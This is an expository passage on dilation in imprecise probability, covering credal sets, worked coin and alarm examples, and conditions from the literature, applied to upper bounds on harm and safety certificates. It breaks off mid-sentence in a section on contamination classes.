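# Dilation: how new evidence can widen imprecise bounds on the probability of harm

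## Credal sets, probability intervals and bounds on harm

Imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy, describes uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a set gives an event a range of probabilities, say from 0.01 to 0.05. Dilation occurs when new evidence widens this range whatever the evidence turns out to be, although one would hope that evidence usually narrows it. This matters to anyone who relies on the top of the range, for example as a cautious figure for the probability that a machine will cause harm, and updates it as observations come in.

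### Conditional probability and partitions

Suppose a factory has records of one machine for 1,000 working days. The alarm sounded on 100 of them. The machine injured someone on 20 days, and the alarm sounded on 15 of those. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities and write $H$ for the harmful event, then $P(H) = 0.02$.

The conditional probability of $H$ given an observation $B$ is the share of $B$'s probability that $H$ also occupies:

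$$P(H \mid B) = \frac{P(H \cap B)}{P(B)}.$$

This is 0.015/0.1, or 0.15, for a day with an alarm and 0.005/0.9, or roughly 0.0056, for a day without one. On the standard Bayesian account of learning, someone who learns only that the alarm has sounded should replace 0.02 with 0.15. Statisticians call 0.02 the prior probability, 0.15 the posterior probability, and the move from one to the other conditioning.

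"Alarm" and "no alarm" form a partition, a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur. "Alarm before noon, first alarm after noon, no alarm" is a finer partition. "Alarm, power cut" is not a partition, because both or neither may occur on a given day.

### Sets of distributions

Now take a new machine with no records. Three engineers study the design and put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. If nothing in the available knowledge favours one of them, an analyst can keep all three distributions. The result is a credal set, a term that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that members of the set give it, and the upper probability is the largest:

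$$\underline{P}(H) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(H), \qquad \overline{P}(H) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(H).$$

Here the lower and upper probabilities of harm are 0.01 and 0.05. The definitions use the infimum and supremum because the values in an infinite set may approach a limit without reaching it. Each function determines the other, because the member of the set that assigns the highest probability to harm also assigns the lowest to its absence: $\overline{P}(H) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } H)$, or 0.05 = 1 − 0.95.

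A probability interval summarizes a credal set but leaves out some of its information. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, a standard example in decision theory, contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while blue and yellow each have the interval from 0 to 2/3. In every member of the credal set, the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3, so a higher probability for one means a lower probability for the other. The two intervals do not show this relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns for this reason against treating the interval as the whole state of belief. Much of what looks paradoxical about dilation depends on relations between events that the intervals leave out.

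Levi also required credal sets to be convex, meaning that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Adding these averages doesn't change the lower and upper probabilities, since an average of two numbers lies between them, but it may not preserve independence. Suppose events $X$ and $Y$ are independent under two distributions, with probability 1/3 each under the first and 2/3 each under the second. Under their equal mixture, each event has probability 1/2, so independence would require "both $X$ and $Y$" to have probability 1/4, but its probability is 5/18.

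### Where credal sets come from

The engineers illustrate the simplest source, disagreement. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes how Levi represented a group that has not settled its differences. He pooled the members' distributions into one set and added all mixtures of them. The alternative is to agree on a compromise distribution, but impossibility results limit such compromises. If two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no single probability-and-value pair other than their own preserves every preference they share. Levi thought one person could be in conflict in the same way as a group, and used the same representation for both.

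Sets also arise when the separate probabilities of two events are known and the connection between the events is not. If $X$ has probability $a$ and $Y$ has probability $b$, the probability that both occur has these limits:

$$\max(0,\, a + b - 1) \;\le\; P(X \text{ and } Y) \;\le\; \min(a,\, b).$$

The upper limit holds because the overlap cannot be larger than either event. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities sum to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. If two events each have probability 1/2, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use this calculation to argue that imprecise probability is not exotic, since it appears whenever someone leaves part of an ordinary model unspecified.

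A third source is doubt about a model that one mostly trusts. The analyst starts from a distribution $P$ and considers a neighbourhood of distributions around it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, study several such neighbourhoods. One is the contamination class, which contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $Q$ may be any distribution. This treats $P$ as right except for a fraction $\varepsilon$, about which the analyst assumes nothing. If $P(H)$ is 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the interval for harm runs from 0.0198 to 0.0298. Another is the total variation neighbourhood, which contains every distribution that differs from $P$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every event. With the same numbers, it gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The choice of neighbourhood is therefore also an assumption, and in this example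 it mainly affects the lower bound.

Finally, there may be too little data to fix a prior. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. A single distribution would typically give heads probability 0.5 in both cases. A credal set can give the first coin exactly 0.5 and the second the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1. Conflicting evidence can also make an interval wide, so width doesn't always show how little evidence there is. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did most to establish the field, tentatively suggested something like this measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which the interval is wide because two equally reliable witnesses disagree, one reporting that a coin favours heads and the other that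 it favours tails.

These sources differ in whether more work could reduce the set to a single probability. Levi used "imprecise" only when a person is committed to a single probability but has not fully identified it, as when someone rounds to five decimal places. He called a probability "indeterminate" when the evidence warrants no single number, so that the set is already a complete description. Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate indeterminacy with a pre-election poll in which 45% of voters pledge to support Smith, 40% pledge to support the opponent and 15% have not made up their minds. Support for Smith then ranges from 0.45 to 0.60, and better polling would not narrow the range, because the remaining voters have not yet chosen a candidate. Most writers now follow Walley and use "imprecise" for both.

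### From an upper probability to a certificate

The upper probability of a specified harmful event $H$ is the harm bound, and a certificate is a statement that the harm bound, computed in a stated model from stated evidence, lies below a stated threshold. The engineers' harm bound of 0.05 supports a certificate at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.03, although two of the three put the probability below 0.03. The bound holds as long as one of the engineers is right, so nobody has to decide which. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for quantitative guarantees of this general sort for AI systems, because testers can look hard for failures and still miss them. The proposal has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a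 verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may cover every input, or it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, it may be an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm that converges as computation increases. The world model is meant to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which probabilities express, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody has a probability to offer. For example, it can include a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to check the specification against all of them, much as an upper probability takes the highest figure in a credal set. The guarantee can depend heavily on what the set contains. In one of the paper's illustrations, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent,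 the combined rate is at most 1/n², which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Without the assumption of independence, the bound is only one in a thousand.

### What evidence ought to do

A certificate rests on evidence, and evidence accumulates. With a single distribution there is a firm limit on how new evidence can affect it. If $B_1, \dots, B_n$ is a partition, the events "$H$ and $B_1$", "$H$ and $B_2$" and so on do not overlap, and together they make up $H$. Adding their probabilities gives the law of total probability:

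$$P(H) = P(H \mid B_1)P(B_1) + \dots + P(H \mid B_n)P(B_n).$$

The prior is therefore an average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to it. For the machine with records, 0.15 × 0.1 plus 0.0056 × 0.9 gives 0.02. The alarm has a one-in-ten chance of sounding, which would raise the probability of harm by 0.13, and a nine-in-ten chance of staying silent, which would lower it by about 0.0144, so the changes cancel on average. So evidence may be certain to change the probability, as it is here, but nobody can expect it to change the probability in a particular direction. Gong and Meng note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that if an observation raises the probability of an event, its absence must lower it. An operator who knew that every possible reading would push the probability of harm above 0.03 would already have to put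 it above 0.03.

Each member of a credal set obeys this law, but the ends of the interval need not, since the member that gives the highest probability after one observation may not give the highest after another. Even so, evidence ordinarily brings the members closer together. Suppose two inspectors give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 that a part has a crack, and agree that a scan is right nine times in ten, whether or not there is a crack. After one clean scan the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.1, and after a second, independent one from about 0.0014 to 0.012. A single scan that shows a crack moves the interval to 0.5–0.9, which is no narrower than before, but a second moves it to 0.9–0.99. One scan of each kind returns the interval to 0.1–0.5. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* reproduces a 1995 passage in which Seidenfeld describes dilation as the opposite of this more familiar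 "shrinking" that comes with shared evidence. The example depends largely on the inspectors' agreement about how accurate the scan is, even though they disagree about how likely the part is to be cracked.

I. J. Good, a statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, was the first person to be told of a case in which a probability interval would widen whatever the evidence showed. He was an early advocate of interval probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that most subjective probabilities belong "only to some interval of values". In 1967 he published an argument that free evidence is worth having before a decision. Levi and the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld wrote to him with the case, and Good replied in print in 1974 in "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous". Gong and Meng credit Good with revealing the effect,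 while Pedersen and Wheeler trace the observation to Levi and Seidenfeld and treat Good's reply as its first published record.

For some time, only specialists studied dilation. Seidenfeld returned to related questions in 1981. Michael Lavine's 1987 doctoral thesis reported dilation in predictions from an exponential distribution, with standard neighbourhoods around the model. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann encountered it in work on expert systems and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Walley's 1991 book includes a version with two coin flips. The first systematic study, by Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, appeared in 1993 and set out conditions under which a credal set dilates. When they reviewed those results at a 1992 workshop on Bayesian robustness in Milan, the invited discussant, Constantinos Goutis, said he had not known of the phenomenon. Philosophers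 took a wider interest only after 2010, when Roger White used a coin puzzle to argue that dilation exposes a defect in imprecise probability.

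## How an observation can widen the interval whatever it shows

Take an event $A$, a credal set and a partition of possible observations $B_1, \dots, B_n$, each with positive probability under every distribution in the set. Condition every distribution on $B_i$, and write $\underline{P}(A \mid B_i)$ and $\overline{P}(A \mid B_i)$ for the lowest and highest results. The partition dilates $A$ if, for every $i$,

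$$\underline{P}(A \mid B_i) \;\le\; \underline{P}(A) \;\le\; \overline{P}(A) \;\le\; \overline{P}(A \mid B_i),$$

and at least one of the two outer inequalities is strict each time. Each later interval then contains the earlier one and is wider. Dilation is strict if both outer inequalities are strict for every observation, so that both ends always move outward.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld use the words in this way, but other authors don't. Pedersen and Wheeler reserve "dilation" for the strict kind and call the looser kind "near dilation", so a theorem about dilation in one paper may not cover everything another paper calls dilation. For strict dilation, Gong and Meng also require the change to be at least some fixed minimum amount whatever is observed. This matters only when there are infinitely many possible observations. For example, if the upper end rises by 0.01 after one possible observation,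 0.001 after another, 0.0001 after a third, and so on without limit, it always rises, but no fixed minimum holds for every observation, so their definition isn't met.

The looser definition is more useful for harm because the lower probability of a harmful event is often already 0 and cannot fall. If the interval goes from 0–0.01 to 0–0.02 after every possible observation, it has dilated, though not strictly, and the upper bound, which is the one that matters for safety, has doubled.

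### Two tosses of a coin

In the standard example, due to Walley, someone tosses a coin twice, and each toss, taken alone, has probability exactly 1/2 of landing heads. But the person may adjust the second toss based on the first result, and nobody else knows in which direction or how strongly.

Let $q$ be the probability that both tosses land heads. The limits on the overlap of two events allow $q$ to be anything from 0 to 1/2. Once $q$ has a value, the other three combinations follow, because every row and column has to add up to 1/2:

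| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | $q$ | $1/2 - q$ |
| First toss tails | $1/2 - q$ | $q$ |

Before anyone sees the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is $q + (1/2 - q)$, which is 1/2 for every $q$. If the first toss lands heads, the probability becomes $q/(1/2)$, or $2q$. If it lands tails, the probability becomes $(1/2 - q)/(1/2)$, or $1 - 2q$. As $q$ runs from 0 to 1/2, each expression takes every value from 0 to 1. Either result therefore turns a probability of exactly 1/2 into the vacuous interval.

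Pedersen and Wheeler interpret the two ends of the interval as opposing hypotheses about how the person tosses the coin. At $q = 1/2$ the second toss always matches the first, and at $q = 0$ it is always the opposite. Before the first toss, the second has a 1/2 probability of heads under both hypotheses, because the first toss is fair. Seeing the first toss removes the randomness that made these probabilities equal. If it shows heads, heads on the second toss is certain under one hypothesis and impossible under the other. The probability stays at 1/2 only at $q = 1/4$, where the tosses are independent.

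The result of the first toss carries information even though the interval after heads is the same as the interval after tails. The hypothesis that gives the second toss probability 1 of heads after one result gives it probability 0 after the other. The two updated credal sets also differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for a similar case. Every distribution in the set after heads gives probability 1 to the first toss having landed heads, and every distribution in the set after tails gives that probability 0.

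Goutis, in the discussion printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, argued that dilation only reveals uncertainty that was already there. He compared the probability of a single event to a projection of the joint distribution, which can be a single point even when the object being projected is spread out. This fits the coin example well, because the probability of two heads ranged from 0 to 1/2 from the beginning, but the exact probability of 1/2 for the second toss did not reveal that range.

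Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial with the same structure. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which a fair draw gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. Nothing else distinguishes them, so the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is exactly 1/2. Once the draw has given Tang treatment I, the answer depends on which treatment works better, and nobody has any idea, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. The same happens if Tang gets treatment II. The initial 1/2 came from the fairness of the draw, not from knowledge about the treatments, and that fairness no longer helps once the result is known.

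Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 study gives a more alarming version of the example. A physician puts a patient's probability of having a fatal disease at 1/2 and plans a blood test for the next day. Whatever the result, conditioning on it will give the physician a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 that the patient has the disease. Whether the patient should allow the test, or even pay to avoid it, is a question about decisions that the probabilities alone don't settle. The figures match Walley's coins if half of such patients have the disease, half test positive, and nobody knows whether a positive result goes with disease or with health. A real diagnostic test normally comes with evidence about which it is.

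### An alarm that nobody has checked against harm

The same arithmetic works at the small probabilities that safety engineers deal with. Let $H$ be harm from a machine on a given day, with probability exactly 0.01, and let $E$ be the event that its alarm sounds, with probability exactly 0.5. One could imagine that the first figure comes from long records of identical machines without alarms, and the second from running the alarm on a test bench where nobody could get hurt. Neither source shows how often the alarm sounds on days when harm occurs. The joint probability $p = P(H \cap E)$ may therefore be anything from 0 to 0.01. Conditioning gives

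$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{p}{0.5} = 2p, \qquad P(H \mid \text{not } E) = \frac{0.01 - p}{0.5} = 0.02 - 2p.$$

Each of these runs from 0 to 0.02 as $p$ varies. Before the reading, the harm bound is 0.01, so a certificate with a threshold of 0.015 holds. After either an alarm or silence, the harm bound is 0.02 and the certificate fails. The operator therefore knows before checking the alarm that checking it will invalidate the certificate.

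The result depends on how often the alarm sounds. Suppose $P(E)$ is 0.1 and everything else is unchanged. The probability of harm is then $p/0.1$ after an alarm and $(0.01 - p)/0.9$ after silence, so the upper ends are 0.1 and about 0.0111. The interval still dilates strictly, since both ranges start at 0 and end above 0.01. But the certificate at 0.015 still holds after silence, which occurs nine times in ten, and fails only after an alarm. It would fail after both readings only if its threshold were between 0.01 and 0.0111. Whether dilation invalidates a certificate therefore depends on how far the upper end moves and how close it was to the threshold to begin with.

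The more probable reading of a simple on-off alarm has a probability of at least 0.5, so the harm bound after it is at most 0.02, twice the original. Finer readings have no such limit. Suppose a dial with ten equally likely positions replaces the alarm, and nobody knows how the positions relate to harm. All of the 0.01 might belong to any one position, so the harm bound becomes 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 wherever the dial points. With a hundred equally likely positions, it becomes 1. Adding positions raises the bound here because each one is another place where the harm might be concentrated.

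### A different worst case for each reading

It seems odd that the harm bound can rise to 0.02 after every reading when the law of total probability makes the prior an average of the possible posteriors. Some values of $p$ in the original example, where the alarm sounds half the time, show how the two fit together:

| Joint probability $p$ | Probability of harm after an alarm | Probability of harm after silence |
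|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0075 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The two posteriors in every row add up to $2p + (0.02 - 2p) = 0.02$, so they cannot both be 0.02. The worst case after an alarm is the distribution with $p = 0.01$, in which harm is impossible when the alarm is silent. The worst case after silence is the distribution with $p = 0$, in which harm is impossible when the alarm sounds.

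The table also shows that no single distribution would make the operator lose the certificate after both readings. The probability of harm exceeds 0.015 after an alarm only if $p$ is greater than 0.0075, and after silence only if $p$ is less than 0.0025. For any $p$ in between, neither reading would raise the probability above 0.015. The certificate fails in both cases because the person computing the bound takes a new maximum after each reading and can choose a different distribution each time.

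When every distribution in the set agrees on the probabilities of the observations, as in this example, a short inequality expresses the point:

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i P(B_i)\,P(H \mid B_i) \;\le\; \sum_i P(B_i) \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(H \mid B_i).$$

The left side is the harm bound before the observation, which uses one distribution for all possible observations. The right side is the average of the harm bounds after the observation, and each term can use a different distribution. With the alarm, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.02. The values are the same for the alarm that sounds one time in ten, since 0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.0111 is 0.02. The two sides are equal if the same distribution gives the highest probability of harm after every possible observation.

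The three prisoners problem, an old puzzle that Gong and Meng analyse in these terms, shows how easily people run the worst cases together. Officials have chosen one of three condemned prisoners at random for parole. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If the second prisoner has the parole, the guard must name the third, and vice versa. If the first prisoner has it, the guard can name either, and names the second with some unknown probability $\delta$. The first prisoner's chance of parole is then

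$$\frac{\delta}{1 + \delta} \;\text{ if the guard names the second,} \qquad \frac{1 - \delta}{2 - \delta} \;\text{ if the guard names the third.}$$

Both expressions range from 0 to 1/2, although the chance was exactly 1/3 beforehand, so this is strict dilation too. The value 1/2 requires $\delta = 1$ in one case and $\delta = 0$ in the other. Each interval is correct given what the prisoner knows, but the two upper ends cannot both hold for the same guard. A prisoner who reasons that the chance will rise to 1/2 whatever the guard says has assumed that the guard always names the second prisoner and also always names the third. Someone could make the same mistake with the alarm by concluding that the true probability of harm is bound to go up.

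Under any single distribution, the probability of harm is not bound to rise, because the possible changes cancel on average. For the same reason, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) prove in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, the interval cannot be certain to narrow when there are finitely many possible observations. Take the distribution that gives harm its highest prior probability. Its posteriors average out to that prior, so at least one of them is as high or higher, and the upper bound on harm after that observation cannot be lower than before. In the finite case, conditioning can therefore make the upper bound certain to rise but not certain to fall. Caprio and Seidenfeld do find a case where the interval is certain to narrow, which they call constriction, but it requires infinitely many possible observations and a set of prior probabilities that excludes its own endpoints.

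### Widening that is not dilation

Intervals often widen without dilating. Suppose the engineers who put the probability of harm from a new machine at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 agree on a trial run that gives the right signal nine times in ten, whether or not the machine will cause harm. A clear result narrows their interval to about 0.001–0.006. A warning moves it to about 0.083–0.32, almost six times as wide as before. Surprising evidence commonly has this effect when people start from different low probabilities. The engineers have learned something, because the whole interval has moved upward, and they could not have known in advance that it would widen.

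One possible observation can also leave the interval unchanged while the others widen it. Suppose the untested alarm has a third state, a power failure, with probability 0.2, and that power failures are known to be independent of harm. Alarm and silence each have probability 0.4. After a power failure, the probability of harm is still exactly 0.01. After an alarm or silence, it runs from 0 to 0.02, as before, because the remaining 0.008 probability of harm could all go with either one. Pedersen and Wheeler call this pseudo-dilation. It is not dilation because the operator might see a power failure, which does not widen the interval.

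There are even cases in which the interval widens after every observation and still does not dilate. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, construct one from just two distributions, which give an event these probabilities:

| | Before | After observation $E_1$ | After observation $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution $P_0$ | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
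| Distribution $P_1$ | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.056 |

The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.625 at first, from 0.273 to 0.833 after $E_1$, and from 0.056 to 0.923 after $E_2$. Both later intervals are wider, but the one after $E_1$ starts slightly above 0.25 and so does not contain the original. The example therefore does not meet the definition of dilation.

That failure makes no difference to someone who relies only on the upper end. If the event were harm and the threshold 0.7, the certificate would hold before the observation and fail after either outcome, as with the alarm. The cause is also the same, since the highest probability comes from $P_1$ after $E_1$ and from $P_0$ after $E_2$. But an interval can also dilate because only its lower end falls, and then the harm bound does not change.

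## Which credal sets dilate, and why dependence matters

In the examples with the coins and the alarm, nobody knew how the observation was related to the event of interest. For a single distribution $P$, a ratio measures this relation:

$$S_P(H,E) = \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(H)\,P(E)} = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}.$$

The ratio is 1 when $H$ and $E$ are independent, above 1 when they are positively correlated ($E$ makes harm more probable), and below 1 when they are negatively correlated ($E$ makes harm less probable). If $H$ is positively correlated with an alarm, it is negatively correlated with silence, because the prior lies between the two posteriors.

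Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, worked out how dilation depends on the correlations that a credal set allows. Their theorems concern closed, convex sets. A closed set contains its limits, so some member attains each lower and upper probability.

### Independence inside the set

If learning whether $E$ occurs strictly dilates the interval for harm, then the member of the set that gives harm the lowest probability after $E$ has a posterior below $\underline{P}(H)$. Its prior is at least $\underline{P}(H)$, so $H$ and $E$ are negatively correlated under that member. By the same reasoning, they are positively correlated under the member that gives harm the highest probability after $E$.

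As a mixture of these two distributions shifts from only the one to only the other, the difference $P(H \cap E) - P(H)P(E)$ changes continuously from negative to positive, so it must be zero for some mixture. That mixture belongs to the set because the set is convex. A closed convex set can therefore dilate only if it contains a distribution under which harm and evidence are independent. Seidenfeld and Wasserman call the collection of all such distributions the surface of independence, so their theorem is that such a set can dilate only if it intersects this surface.

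The theorem fails without convexity. One nonconvex set contains only two hypotheses about Walley's coin tosses, that the second toss always matches the first and that it never does. This set dilates even though the tosses are dependent under both hypotheses. A convex set containing both would also include their equal mixture, under which the tosses are independent.

If the dependence has the same direction under every member of a set, the set does not dilate, even if the strength of the dependence is unknown. Suppose an alarm makes harm more probable under every member, but by different amounts. Every member's probability of harm then falls after silence, by the first half of the argument, so the harm bound falls too.

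An independent member doesn't guarantee dilation, however. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also give a sufficient condition for a two-way partition. Among the members that give harm its lowest prior probability, some must correlate $H$ positively with $E$ and others negatively, and the same must hold among the members that give harm its highest prior probability. This is sufficient because a member with the lowest prior has a posterior below $\underline{P}(H)$ after $E$ if its correlation is negative, and after "not $E$" if its correlation is positive. The upper end works the same way. The untested alarm meets this condition because every member gives harm a probability of exactly 0.01, so every member has both the lowest and the highest prior. Whenever the prior is exact, a set dilates strictly if it leaves the direction of the dependence open.

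Dilation can also occur when the sufficient condition fails. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* contains a pair of distributions that give an event these probabilities:

| | Before | After $E$ | After "not $E$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution $P_1$ | 0.31 | 0.026 | 0.484 |
| Distribution $P_2$ | 0.21 | 0.328 | 0.026 |

The prior interval 0.21–0.31 lies inside both posterior intervals, 0.026–0.328 and 0.026–0.484, so it dilates. But only $P_2$ gives the event its lowest prior probability, and under $P_2$ the event is positively correlated with $E$, so no member of the credal set combines the lowest prior with a negative correlation.

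### Looking for an exact condition

Pedersen and Wheeler tried to close the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions. They consider all the members whose posteriors are close to the lowest or highest posterior, as well as the members that attain it. Their proposed condition is that for every observation $B_i$ there is a distance $r_i > 0$ such that

$$P(H \mid B_i) < \underline{P}(H \mid B_i) + r_i \;\Rightarrow\; S_P(H, B_i) < 1,$$
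$$P(H \mid B_i) > \overline{P}(H \mid B_i) - r_i \;\Rightarrow\; S_P(H, B_i) > 1.$$

The condition is that members of the credal set near the bottom of the new interval have a negative correlation, and members near the top have a positive one. Strict dilation implies this condition. Pedersen and Wheeler claimed that the condition also implies strict dilation, but Nielsen and Stewart showed that it does not.

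Their counterexample consists of the two distributions with priors of 0.625 and 0.25 that earlier illustrated widening without dilation, and all their mixtures. After $E_1$, the lowest posterior, 0.273, comes from the distribution with prior 0.625, so the correlation is negative. The highest posterior, 0.833, comes from the distribution with prior 0.25, so the correlation is positive. Mixtures close to either distribution have a correlation of the same sign as that distribution, and the condition also holds after $E_2$. Yet the interval doesn't dilate, because 0.273 is above the lowest prior in the set, 0.25. The condition relates each posterior to the prior of the same distribution, whereas dilation depends on the lowest and highest priors in the whole set. Pedersen and Wheeler's proof contains a related error. It requires a distribution whose posterior is close to the lowest posterior,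 but uses one whose prior is close to that number. They restated the result in 2015 with explicit limits on the distances, but the same example refutes that version.

For two-way partitions, Wasserman and Seidenfeld already had a condition that works in both directions. Strict dilation occurs exactly when, for each of the two observations, the dependence ratio satisfies

$$S_P < \frac{\underline{P}(H)}{P(H)} \;\text{ where the posterior is lowest,} \qquad S_P > \frac{\overline{P}(H)}{P(H)} \;\text{ where it is highest.}$$

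In the counterexample, $S_P$ is 0.273/0.625, or about 0.44, where the posterior after $E_1$ is lowest. For dilation, it would have to be below 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. Since $S_P$ times the prior is the posterior, this condition is little more than the definition of dilation rearranged. But it shows that a correlation of the right sign produces dilation only if it is strong enough to outweigh the disagreement about the prior.

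Wasserman and Seidenfeld make this precise for a set generated by two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. Suppose that $P$ gives harm the lower prior and correlates it negatively with $E$, while $Q$ correlates it positively, and that the difference between $P(H \cap E)$ and $P(H)P(E)$ has the same size $\gamma$ under both. Dilation then occurs exactly when

$$\gamma > |P(H) - Q(H)| \cdot \max\{P(\text{not } E),\, Q(\text{not } E)\}.$$

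Suppose two engineers put the probability of harm at 0.010 and 0.014, and agree that an alarm will sound half the time. The right-hand side is 0.002. If $\gamma$ is 0.003, the interval becomes 0.004–0.020 after an alarm and 0.008–0.016 after silence, so it dilates. If $\gamma$ is 0.001, the interval becomes 0.008–0.016 after an alarm, but after silence both engineers arrive at 0.012, even though they still disagree about whether an alarm is a good or a bad sign.

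### What known independence rules out

If $H$ and $E$ are independent under every distribution in a credal set, then $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$ for each one, and conditioning on $E$ leaves the interval for the probability of $H$ unchanged. Adding mixtures of these distributions to the set does not change the interval either. $H$ and $E$ may be dependent under a mixture, but its posterior is a weighted average of the members' posteriors and so lies within their range.

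Knowing that two things are independent is different from having no reason to think they are connected. Someone who knows of no link between an alarm and harm may still be unable to rule one out, and their credal set then contains some distributions in which the alarm makes harm more likely and others in which it makes harm less likely. Observing the alarm can therefore dilate the bounds on the probability of harm, which could not happen if the two were known to be independent.

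"Independent" also has several meanings when there is more than one distribution, and Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish three. Complete stochastic independence requires every distribution in the set to satisfy $P(H \cap E) = P(H)P(E)$. Epistemic irrelevance of $E$ to $H$ is weaker, and requires only that learning either $E$ or "not $E$" leave the interval for $H$ unchanged. Epistemic independence requires $E$ and $H$ each to be irrelevant to the other. With a single distribution, the three are equivalent, apart from events of probability zero.

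Evidence can be irrelevant to an interval of probabilities without being stochastically independent of harm under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose the engineers who put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 all expect an alarm half the time. The engineers at 0.01 and 0.05 consider the alarm useless, while the one at 0.02 would move to 0.03 after an alarm and to 0.01 after silence. The interval remains 0.01–0.05 in either case, even though one engineer would learn from the alarm. Pedersen and Wheeler recommend building such knowledge of irrelevance into the credal set. They call dilation improper when the interval widens only because the set misrepresents what its user knows about how the events are related.

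Even when two events are known to be independent, other events built from them can dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if any event has an imprecise probability, adding two suitable independent coins always produces some event that dilates. Take the engineers' interval of 0.01–0.05 for $H$, a fair coin, and a second coin that lands heads with probability 0.485. Let $G$ be the event that harm occurs or the second coin lands heads, or both. Its probability runs from 0.490 to 0.511; the second coin is included only so that this interval contains 1/2. Now let $F$ be the event that $G$ occurs and the fair coin lands heads, or that $G$ fails and it lands tails. $F$ has probability exactly 1/2, because the fair coin is independent of $G$. But if the fair coin lands heads, $F$ has the same interval as $G$, 0.490–0.511, and if it lands tails, the interval is 0.489–0.510.

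So anyone who admits such coins and wants no event to dilate must give every event an exact probability. Giving up all imprecision would be a big sacrifice just to keep $F$ from dilating, since no operator would ever want to know about $F$. Wasserman and Seidenfeld acknowledged that they had no measure of how often dilating events are ones people care about, and they advised robust Bayesians not to worry yet, but not to dismiss dilation either.

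### Contaminated models

Let $R$ be the base distribution of a neighbourhood, the one that the analyst mostly trusts. In the contamination class, whose members are the mixtures $(1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon Q$, the interval for harm has these ends:

$$\underline{P}(H) = (1-\varepsilon)R(H), \qquad \overline{P}(H) = (1-\varepsilon)R(H) + \varepsilon.$$

After $E$, they become

$$\underline{P}(H \mid E) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)R(H \cap E)}{(1-\varepsilon)R(E) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \overline{P}(H \mid E) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)R(H \cap E) + \varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)R(E) + \varepsilon}.$$

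The upper end occurs when the arbitrary distribution $Q$ puts all its weight on "$H$ and $E$", and the lower end when it puts all its weight on "$E$ without $H$".

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.001 and $R(H)$ be 0.01, with the alarm independent of harm in the base distribution. The upper bound on the probability of harm starts at 0.0110. If the base probability of an alarm is 0.5, the bound rises to 0.0120 whether or not the alarm sounds. If the base probability is only 0.01, the bound rises to about 0.10 when the alarm sounds, and from 0.01099 to 0.01100 when it doesn't. The bound rises so much after a rare alarm because $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the alarm's base probability. Once the alarm has sounded, contamination can account for up to about a tenth of the remaining probability, and all of that could be harm.

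Whether a contamination class dilates turns out to depend on a simple comparison. Consider the distribution that puts all of $Q$'s weight on "$H$ and $E$". It gives the highest probability of harm both before the observation and after $E$. Its prior is an average of its two posteriors, and its posterior after "not $E$" is just $R(H \mid \text{not } E)$, because it has put no contamination there. So the harm bound rises after $E$ exactly when $R(H \mid \text{not } E)$ is below the old harm bound. The same reasoning with "$E$ without $H$" shows that the lower end falls after $E$ exactly when $R(H \mid \text{not } E)$ is above the old lower end. For an alarm, strict dilation therefore occurs exactly when both base posteriors lie strictly inside the prior interval. Seidenfeld and Wasserman's original condition is equivalent. With $d = R(H \cap E) - R(H)R(E)$, it requires

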